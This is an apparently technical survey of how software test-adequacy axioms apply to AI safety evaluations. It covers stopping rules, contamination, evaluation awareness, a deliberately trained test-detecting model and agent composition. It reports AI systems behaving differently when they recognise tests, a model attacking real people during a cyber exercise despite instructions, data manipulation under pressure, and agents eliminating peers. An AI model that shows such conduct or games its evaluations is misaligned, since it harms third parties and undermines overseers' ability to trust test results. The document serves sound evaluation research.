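Sequential testing allows repeated looks at the data but requires stronger evidence at each one. Pocock's version uses the same cut-off at every look, strict enough to keep the overall error rate at 5%. With five looks, a result is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.016, instead of 0.05.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply this method to AI benchmarks. They offer six reasons to stop:

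- The difference between two models is statistically significant.
- Two models are equivalent to within a chosen margin.
- The estimate of a model's score is precise enough.
- The score is clearly above or below a threshold.
- A worthwhile difference looks unlikely.
- More data would add little precision.

The method was tested on results from 206 models that process images and text. It used about 20% of the full benchmark to estimate a score to within 2.5 points. In 1,000 comparisons between pairs of strong models, it could tell 76% of the pairs apart, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples.

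The method assumes that observations are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, and that the tester fixes the number of looks in advance. The second assumption is doubtful for safety tests with only one or two failures. Stopping because more examples would barely narrow the confidence interval is also risky when failures are rare. In their data, going from 8,000 examples to 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7, which hardly seems worth the extra testing. But if no example produced a failure, the same 6,400 additional examples would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.038% to 0.021%.

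Pilditch's stopping tool, built at the UK AI Security Institute, has a safeguard for this problem. The tool normally stops when its interval for a score is less than five points wide. The interval could become that narrow after about 60 trials without a failure, but a model that fails 4% of the time has a 9% chance of producing such a run. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping. The tool would have cut the number of trials in nine main experiments by 57% to 97%. None of those experiments had a rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

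Another approach doesn't require a fixed number of looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat testing as a series of bets. For example, a tester starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a model fails at least 1% of the time. Each clean result multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

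0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the tester loses money on average. The chance that such bets ever turn $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the tester can check after every prompt and stop at $20 with at most a 5% chance of error. This takes 332 clean results, compared with 299 for a single planned look. If one prompt fails along the way, it takes 587 prompts in total.

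Zhou and colleagues designed their method for testers who choose each test based on earlier results. Such testers look for hard cases, so their results can't be used to estimate an average failure rate. Finding a weakness proves that the model has one, but passing the audit supports a claim of general robustness only if their way of choosing tests would eventually find any weakness that exists.

### Tests that leak into training

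*CELEUS* (2026), another method for stopping early, assumes that the model is fixed before anyone draws the test items. Developers can violate this assumption through contamination or adaptive overfitting, which *Ecosystem*, a textbook chapter on benchmarks from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats separately. In contamination, test items end up in the training data, so the model may have learned how to respond to those particular items. In adaptive overfitting, the model never trains on the items, but the developer keeps using the scores to decide what to change.

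Reporting only the best result can make an evaluation very misleading even if every score is accurate. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 1% of prompts, and tests each version on 299 fresh random prompts. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the evaluation looks like good evidence of a failure rate below 1%.

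Both problems violate the assumption that the developer built and chose the system independently of the tests. Strictly speaking, they don't violate monotonicity, because a retrained model is a different program, and a test set that was adequate for the old model may be inadequate for the new one. A published test set can therefore become less adequate with each new generation of models even if its contents stay the same.

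Stanford AIMS Lab suggests refreshing tasks to address contamination, and using protected test sets that limit how much each score reveals to address adaptive overfitting. A developer could also hold back some prompts and run them only once, on the version it intends to release. Leaked prompts can stay in the test set as long as they don't count towards adequacy, because then they can't substitute for fresh ones.

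### An agent that remembers its tests

Suppose a tester gives an agent with long-term memory 50 chances in a row to steal a password. By the thirtieth, its memory contains 29 passwords that were suspiciously easy to steal. If the agent infers that it is being tested and behaves well from then on, the last 20 results provide little evidence of how it would treat the first password it found in deployment.

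Adding tests to a set is different from running them in sequence. The formal definition assumes that testing leaves the system unchanged, so every test in t runs on the same system p. Here the first test runs on p₀, the agent before testing, the second on p₁, the agent with one test in its memory, and so on. The order therefore matters, and the results describe 50 slightly different systems.

The simplest solution is to restore the agent's original memory before each test. Then all 50 tests apply to p₀, and adding a 51st can't affect the others. But users will give the agent months of memories, so a tester should also run longer histories, counting each whole history as a single test even if it contains fifty situations.

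A system can also change during testing if a provider replaces the model behind its online service without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect this. Forty items were enough to tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Matching individual responses on 500 items identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

They also told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models were cautious only on certain requests, a statistical check for odd patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of cases, with a 10% false alarm rate. It caught only 35% when the model was cautious throughout, but comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84%. An agent that became cautious halfway through a sequence might be detectable in a similar way. But these models were following instructions,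 and a model trained to hide the change could be harder to catch.

### Matched pairs and increasing returns

One way to find out whether signs of testing affect a model is to send it the same request with and without them. Measuring the effect requires both versions. Suppose there are N such pairs, and let M(t) be the share of pairs for which the test set t contains both versions.

Scoring by these pairs violates Zhu and Hall's law of diminishing returns, as did scoring by the earlier pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Let x be a request without signs of testing and x* the same request with them. The law requires x* to raise the score of the empty set by at least as much as it raises the score of {x}. But adding x* to the empty set completes no pair, so the score stays at 0, while adding it to {x} completes one pair and raises the score by 1/N.

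The measurement satisfies the other four axioms. It is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the exhaustive set, it never falls as tests are added, and it converges because there are finitely many pairs. The law of diminishing returns is therefore the only reason to reject it, and seems a poor one. Suppose one team runs 200 requests without signs of testing and another runs the same 200 requests with signs of testing. Each team's tests score 0 separately and 1 when combined, but the law implies that a combined score can't exceed the sum of the separate scores.

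Increasing returns also affect how testers should choose tests. A program that always adds the single test that raises the score most would never start, because no first test raises the score. The program has to add tests in pairs, and each pair raises the score by 1/N.

The first version of a request shows whether the model refuses it, but that bears on a different claim. A test set can be halfway to showing that a model refuses harmful requests without showing anything about whether signs of testing matter.

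### Redundant items and diminishing returns

Ordinary benchmark items behave much more as Zhu and Hall expected. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks to up to 192 models. They removed 188 items that had no valid answers or on which every model got the same result. Many of the rest overlapped. Models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so a tester who has run one benchmark would learn little more about how models compare from running the other.

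The researchers could approximate the suite's results with very few items. Three 25-item tests, one for each broad ability they identified, ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full suite, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. For three benchmarks, ten items chosen based on a model's earlier answers estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

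But an item can be redundant for comparing models and still matter for safety. If all 192 models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, the request doesn't help rank them, but a developer would still want to try it on a new model. Short tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. Even if a model passes on ten random prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

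Diminishing returns should therefore be dropped as a general requirement. It applies to repeated measurement of the same thing, but matched pairs show that a good criterion can lack it.

### A repaired monotonicity

Monotonicity is worth keeping, but its definition needs a small change before it fits language models. A test is now an input with a number of runs, so running a prompt ten times instead of five replaces one test with another and doesn't technically add anything to the set. Let t ≤ t′ mean that every input in t is also in t′, with at least as many runs. For behavioural tests, the repaired axiom is:

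If t ≤ t′ and C(p, s, t, o, e) is true, then C(p, s, t′, o, e) is true.

Passing plays no part in C. The axiom applies under four conditions:

- Every test starts from the same state of the system, or a whole sequence counts as one test.
- The developer did not use the tests that earn credit, or their results, to train or select the system.
- The tester keeps every result.
- The tester sets the stopping rule in advance and allows for any repeated looks.

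Internals-based tests need a further condition, that the instrument stays fixed when tests are added, because testers often build their instruments from data. Suppose a tester uses a sample of prompts to find ten patterns of activity inside a model, and the test set activates eight of them, for a coverage of 0.8. The tester then adds new prompts to both the test set and the sample, and finds 20 patterns, of which the enlarged test set activates 12. Coverage has fallen to 0.6 even though the tester removed no tests, because the two scores measure coverage of different lists of patterns.

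The same applies to a probe that judges results. Retraining it on additional tests changes the oracle o, so a response that passed before may now fail. For internals-based tests, monotonicity therefore requires testers to freeze the probe, the list of patterns and any thresholds before they start counting. If a test alters the model's activations, the tester also has to undo the change before the next test. Testers can improve their instruments later, but they must then rescore all the old tests with the new version.

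## Whether models that behave alike can need different tests

Antiextensionality is the axiom that bears most directly on internals-based tests. It requires that some pair of programs with identical behaviour have different adequate test sets. Branch coverage satisfies this axiom. An extensional criterion, such as requirement coverage, treats two systems alike whenever they give the same outputs for all inputs, so it fails the axiom.

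For language models, "the same output" must mean the same probability of every response to every prompt. Two separately trained models practically never match this closely, and testers couldn't confirm it if they did. Testers are much more likely to find two models that behave alike on the tested prompts but may differ on others. Two models that match on every prompt are equally safe, but a match on the tested prompts alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, testing only the ages 3 and 30 doesn't distinguish the faulty ticket program from a correct one.

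### The argument that only behaviour matters

The case against the axiom goes like this:

1. A safety claim is about what a model does, such as whether it helps people make weapons.
2. If two models behave identically on all inputs, the claim is therefore true of both or false of both.
3. A test set is adequate if passing it gives good enough reason to believe the claim.
4. So a test set that is adequate for one of the models is adequate for the other.

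The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the third premise is about reasons for belief, and the tester doesn't know that the two models behave identically. The first premise is still mostly right. Although developers publish some claims about internals, release decisions are about harm, and an intention that never affects any output does no harm. The second premise follows from the first, and the third is a reasonable account of what adequacy is for.

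Suppose two correct ticket programs accept ages from 0 to 120. One compares the visitor's age with a single cutoff and charges one of two prices. The other looks up the price in a hand-typed table of 121 lines. A tester who has read the first program needs to test only ages 5 and 6, because those two results establish the cutoff and both prices. In the second program, a typo in the line for 43-year-olds would show up only in a test of age 43, so the tester needs to test all 121 ages. The programs behave identically, but only the first one's code supports what Bernot calls a uniformity hypothesis.

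Something similar could happen with language models. A tester might find that part of one model responds to signs of testing and affects whether the model refuses, and find nothing like it in another model. The tester then has a reason to distrust clean results from the first model, even if both models would give the same responses to every prompt anyone ever sends.

A tester who sees only outputs has to treat two models alike whenever their test results match, unless the tester knows something else about the models, such as how the developer trained them. The argument against the axiom therefore succeeds for behavioural tests but fails for tests that examine a model's internals.

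### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about models that match only on the tests. Let H be the set of conversations that an evaluation can produce, and let z be any signal that correlates with being tested, such as a standard safety preamble. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Finite evaluation: the evaluator sees behaviour only on H, which is finite.
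- Conditional expressivity: some possible models can vary their behaviour with z.
- Latent divergence: two possible models behave identically on H and differently outside it.

It concludes that the evaluation can't distinguish those two models. In the proof, the probability of a conversation is a product, with one factor for each message from the evaluator and one for each response from the model, averaged over the signals the model might receive. The evaluator's factors are the same for both models, and by the third assumption the models' factors are the same too. Both models therefore produce any given set of results with equal probability, so any rule for judging the results will accept both models equally often.

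The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion, since an evaluation can't distinguish two models that behave identically throughout it. The proof doesn't use the second assumption. The faulty and correct ticket programs satisfy the other two when tested on ages 3 and 30, even though ticket software can't detect that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, and its importance depends on whether such pairs exist among real models.

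Whether a model can recognize tests affects what adding more of them can reveal. If the tests are a random sample of real prompts, running more of them makes a difference between two models more likely to show up. But if every test carries a signal that real use lacks, a model that behaves well only when it sees the signal will pass no matter how many tests the tester adds.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. The grid's bridge always has blue guardrails in the evaluation, but has them only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are sparse. In 100,000 evaluation runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4% of the time.

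### How far behaviour can differ

The same paper derives a limit on the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. A model can respond to its setting only through what it sees, so its responses can't contain more information about the setting than its input does. Let I be the information that the input carries about whether this is a test, assuming tests and real use are equally likely. The unit is the nat, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Let V be the largest difference, over all possible outcomes, between an outcome's probability in tests and its probability in deployment. Then

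V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.02, V can be as large as √0.04 = 0.2. The bound therefore allows a model that never misbehaves in tests to misbehave in 20% of real uses.

A clue that points to the right setting 60% of the time provides only about 0.02 nats of information. If a model misbehaves exactly when the clue points to deployment, it misbehaves in 40% of tests and 60% of real uses. This gap of 20 percentage points is almost exactly the maximum the bound allows. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 percentage points, the information I would have to be at most 0.0000005 nats.

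If a model can always recognise a test, I is 0.69 nats and the bound is about 1.18. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The same is true whenever I is at least 0.5 nats.

Applying the bound is difficult because I includes every difference between test inputs and real ones. If the tests are about nerve agents and the real prompts are about homework, I is high even if nothing suggests a test. The bound needs a maximum for I, but a classifier trained to distinguish test transcripts from real ones gives only a minimum, because the model may detect clues that the classifier misses. Long agent tasks make this worse, since the model can collect clues over hundreds of steps.

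*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition against real deployment data and separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. The distinction is useful because testers can often fix an unrealistic environment, for instance by replacing implausible file names, but will find it harder to disguise a task that people rarely set outside tests.

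A high I doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests, because the model may ignore the clues.

### A model trained to switch

To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples and called the result Chameleon. It learned to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and "comply" when it indicated deployment. On new user prompts with the same two system prompts, Chameleon chose the right label 100% of the time.

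Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning. Across 2,880 cases, the model gave the right label 15.9% of the time and neither label in two thirds of cases. In the 1,440 cases where the reworded prompt indicated deployment, it output "refuse" 501 times and "comply" once. So a tester who knew the model had a deployment mode, but didn't know the exact wording that triggered it, would almost never have seen that mode.

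This shows that someone with a single GPU can build a model that switches its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Chameleon's switch also depended on particular words, and the model showed no general ability to recognise tests.

Santos-Grueiro suggests that a tester could use records of activations to distinguish models that give the same responses, if their internal computations differ. But to tell which model was safe, the tester would also need to know how that difference affected the models' behaviour.

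### Recognition inside open models

Evaluation awareness, in the sense that matters for adequacy, means that a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Many studies use the term to mean only that the model recognises a test, which may not affect its behaviour.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models say about being tested to what their activations reveal. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the paired prompts as the direction for a probe, then tried the probe on real users' messages and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

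They measured the probe's success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe rates a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user message. Guessing scores 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses. The probe also failed to predict which prompts would produce such remarks. The correlation between its scores and the remarks stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models the peak correlation was lower than the peak for a random direction.

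When the researchers added the direction to the models' activations, the models talked more about being tested. The average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can affect what a model says, but the experiment didn't measure whether the models became more or less safe. User messages and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

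*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models largely lost their ability to identify tests when the researchers moved the prompts into a different format, where the best AUROC was 0.622. Much of the apparent recognition was therefore recognition of format. Probes of the models' activations did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.86. When the researchers steered a model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate of attacks using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench shifted by 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no effect.

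Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer, and steering towards "evaluation" made it riskier. This result is the reverse of the usual worry that models behave well only when someone is watching. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. A test that a model recognises can therefore overstate a danger as well as understate it, so a developer can't correct for this recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

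### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident raised the question of whether a frontier model behaved badly because it thought it was in a simulation. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas".

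In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no statements to all 16.

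Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it needed about four statements, on average, to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

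Anthropic got a similar result in its September 2026 assessment of other incidents. During a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly said it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

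Anthropic first explained these attacks by saying that Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its analyses of activations gave weak evidence that some of Claude's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. This is some reason to examine a model's internals when the tester needs to know whether it recognised a test.

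If a model attacks whether or not its target is real, its claim that the target was simulated is a poor reason to dismiss the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that models also say this in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. Their own replays were also simulated, so Mythos 5 might have seen through the added statements, but the researchers don't think this undermines their main results.

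### Equal scores, different tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a model is given a cybersecurity challenge and could attack an outsider to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
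|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but need different follow-up tests. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked difficult, so a tester should make the attack easier and see whether it then goes ahead. For Opus 5.5, the tester should worry more about recognition, because Anthropic's recent models often suspected that they were in a test of alignment. A criterion that looked only at whether the models delivered malicious code would miss this. (The stated reasons are outputs, so the two models' behaviour wasn't strictly identical.)

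Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the scenario as one 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models showed much more awareness of being tested. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could therefore come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

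GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, because its 32% attack rate could overestimate how often it would attack in real use. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, and it might attack less if it thought the targets were real. But the attacks still violated its instructions, and the Mythos 5 results show that a model's statements about being in a simulation can have little effect on what it does.

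### Rewriting the weights

A criterion that uses a model's internals can also distinguish between models it should treat alike. Weyuker's renaming axiom prevents this for ordinary programs by requiring that renaming a program's variables not affect whether its tests are adequate. Neural networks need a similar rule, because engineers can change a network's weights without changing its outputs.

Neuron coverage, for example, counts a neuron as covered if some test raises its activation above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a neuron's highest activation in the tests is 0.3. The neuron outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and any constant added to its input raises its highest activation on the same tests to 0.6, so the neuron is now covered. Halving its outgoing weights cancels the doubling, so the model's output stays the same for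 every prompt. For instance, a later neuron connected to it by a weight of 4 used to receive 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and now receives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

A developer could repeat this for every neuron that the tests activate even slightly, and raise coverage as far as those neurons allow. Many current language models use a different kind of neuron, which multiplies two numbers together, but doubling one of those numbers and halving the outgoing weights has the same effect. Reordering the neurons in a layer also preserves the outputs, so a criterion shouldn't depend on how the neurons are numbered. Whether neuron coverage helps to find failures is a separate question that requires experiments.

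The requirement that adequacy never change when somebody rewrites the weights without changing the function is too strong. Any two networks with the same architecture and the same outputs count as rewritings of each other in this sense, so the criterion would be extensional for networks of that architecture. It would have to treat two such networks alike even if one worked like the ticket program with a cutoff and the other like the hand-typed table.

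The rule should therefore cover only rewritings that preserve the computation as well as its result. Suppose a fixed linear map converts every activation of p into the corresponding activations of p′ and back, and the two models give the same outputs. Then a test set that is adequate for p should be adequate for p′, as long as testers convert their instruments too. If a probe multiplied the rescaled neuron's activation by 10, it should now multiply it by 5. The earlier requirement to freeze instruments applies while the weights stay the same.

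The simplest way to fix neuron coverage is to set each neuron's threshold relative to its own activations, for instance at the level it exceeds on 10% of a fixed sample of prompts. Doubling the activations then doubles the threshold, so whether the neuron counts as covered doesn't change.

### Which version to require

Adequacy criteria for behavioural tests should drop antiextensionality, because a tester who sees only outputs has no basis for treating two models differently when their outputs match. The tester should instead state how much they assume the model's behaviour could differ between tests and real use, and give evidence for that assumption. Comparing responses to matched requests with and without signs of testing can provide some of that evidence.

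For internals-based tests, the original axiom is too weak, because one arbitrary rule, like the earlier one about the number 17, is enough to satisfy it. A more useful version is:

Suppose an intervention on a model's activations shows that recognising a test changes the behaviour that a safety claim is about. A set of tests is then adequate for that model only if it also measures the behaviour when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. This applies even if the same set is adequate for another model that gives the same responses to every test in it.

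The steering experiment on HarmBench would trigger this requirement, because it changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Heidari and colleagues' experiment would not, because it only showed a change in what the models said about being tested. A probe that detects when a model recognises a test isn't enough either, since the model may recognise the test and still behave the same.

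A tester could meet the requirement by removing the clues from the tests or by steering the model so that it stops recognising them. But at some settings, steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, which could look like perfect safety, so the tester should check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks.

This version of the axiom could also discourage developers from looking inside their models, since those who find that their model recognises the tests have to run more tests. Developers with no internal evidence should therefore have to assume that their model may recognise the tests.

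## Whether adequacy carries over to parts, combinations and changed models

Developers keep changing a model after they test it, by putting it into new products, connecting it to tools and training it further. Three of Weyuker's axioms deal with such changes. Antidecomposition concerns the parts of a tested program, anticomposition concerns programs built from tested parts, and general multiple change concerns programs that differ only in details such as their constants. Each axiom requires only that adequacy sometimes fails to carry over, but a developer with a new version needs to know when it carries over.

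### A model tested inside one product

Suppose the museum's software prints a list of the day's tickets in order of sale. It records each ticket as it sells, so the list is already in order, but a cautious programmer passes it through a general sorting routine. The routine compares neighbouring entries and swaps any pair in the wrong order. The swapping code never runs, however many days of sales the testers try. If it contains a fault, nobody will notice until someone uses the routine to sort visitors by surname.

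A developer runs the same risk if it tests a model only inside one product and later sells access to it through a general interface. The product's system prompt may account for some of the good test results. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in chat, then matching requests with tools available. When the system prompt contained safety reminders, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe tool calls on 3% of the requests it had refused in chat. With a neutral system prompt, it did so on 25%. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 11% and 37%. Tests with the reminders are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when customers write their own system prompts.

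The job a product gives the model can matter even more. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. In two of its scenarios, the model had to check whether experimental data met statistical thresholds and then write a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. This is only one pair of scenarios, but a developer whose product wrote grant applications would have seen mostly honest reports.

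### Adding tools to a model

Anticomposition applies to AI agents, which consist of a model, its tools and the software that connects them.

Gupta and colleagues gave models tools that could, for example, transfer money, retrieve patient records and change grades, and a program checked each call for forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the tool condition also named the tool to use, so the availability of tools was not the only difference from chat.

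*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled example. It tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with pictures. Giving the models tools such as zooming and text recognition made every model refuse less often on all three benchmarks. The average rate of failing to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The models failed to refuse about 34% of the time with either the real or the fake tool. Testing the fake tool alone would reveal nothing dangerous, since it only returns a picture the model already has. Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool outputs bury the original request. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6%, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

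A combination can also be dangerous when each part behaves as it did alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this result, and describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal. The same problem may affect adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the safety assumptions under which developers evaluated each adapter may no longer hold after several are merged.

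Some combinations affect safety scores much more than others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, and it lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

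This happened partly because many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options. Nothing was wrong with the model or the questions, so only a test of the assembled system could reveal this fault. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that developers don't sufficiently test the code that connects an agent's parts, which is where this kind of fault would occur.

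The averages also hide large differences between models. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who relied on the average, or on results from another company's model, could be wrong even about whether map-reduce raises or lowers their own model's score.

### The rules that a group of agents works under

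Agents working together also need rules, for instance about who takes over when one fails. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (July 2026), Chen kept the agents and task the same and changed a single rule.

In Chen's game, three agents have a total of 12 units of resources and up to three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. Each is told to survive and become the richest. If the fund is short after a round, a rule determines who is eliminated, and if it is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents could contribute all 10 themselves. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent, they can get rid of it by contributing nothing in the first round.

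Chen tried five rules on 228 combinations of resources and targets, with seven models, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

| Who is eliminated after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agent the others vote out | 18% | 76% | 47% |
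| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the seven models, changing the rule moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points. The agents were the same under every rule, so no test of a single agent could have distinguished the five systems.

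The results depended on the wording of the rule as well as its effect. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions said that the poorest agent would lose. When Chen deleted that sentence and kept the payoffs the same, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games without the sentence, it was 65%, because agents could work out the rule by seeing who was eliminated.

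The percentages don't predict how agents will behave in an office, because the game is simple, the agents can't talk to each other, and some of the models are old. The instruction to become the richest also encourages ruthlessness, although GPT-5.1 still sacrificed the poorest agent in 68% of games when Chen gave it a cooperative goal instead. The study is strong evidence for anticomposition because only the rule changed.

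*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that adequacy carries over from single agents to groups. It constructs groups of simple agents that differ only in whom they may communicate with. Deciding whether such a group is unsafe on given inputs is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The paper concludes that observing agents in isolation can't establish whether the system is safe.

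### Fine-tuned models have the same shape

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, changes the model's weights but usually not its sequence of arithmetic operations, much like changing the constants in a program. Fine-tuned versions of one architecture therefore have the same shape in Weyuker's sense, even if developers trained one to write code and another to comply with every harmful request.

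Weyuker proved a strange result about any criterion that includes the correctness condition but violates general multiple change. If a test set T is adequate for a program P, every program of the same shape as P passes T. This is because the criterion ignores differences between programs of the same shape, so T is adequate for all of them, and the correctness condition requires a program to pass any test set that is adequate for it.

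For language models this is absurd, because it would leave no useful safety tests. Someone can fine-tune a model to fail nearly any test, so that test can't be part of an adequate set for the fine-tuned version. By the theorem, it can't be part of an adequate set for the original model either.

The repaired monotonicity axiom avoids this result by dropping the correctness condition. The same 400 prompts can then be adequate for both the original model and its fine-tuned version. But the developer still has to run them on both, because the two models may give different results.

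Fine-tuning can change a model's safety evaluation results a great deal, even when the training data is harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary material such as maths problems, code and legal text, producing 16 new models. Fifteen of the 16 refused fewer harmful requests than the original models. Training on maths never lowered the average refusal rate by more than 5.6 points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B, from 78.1% to 13.6%.

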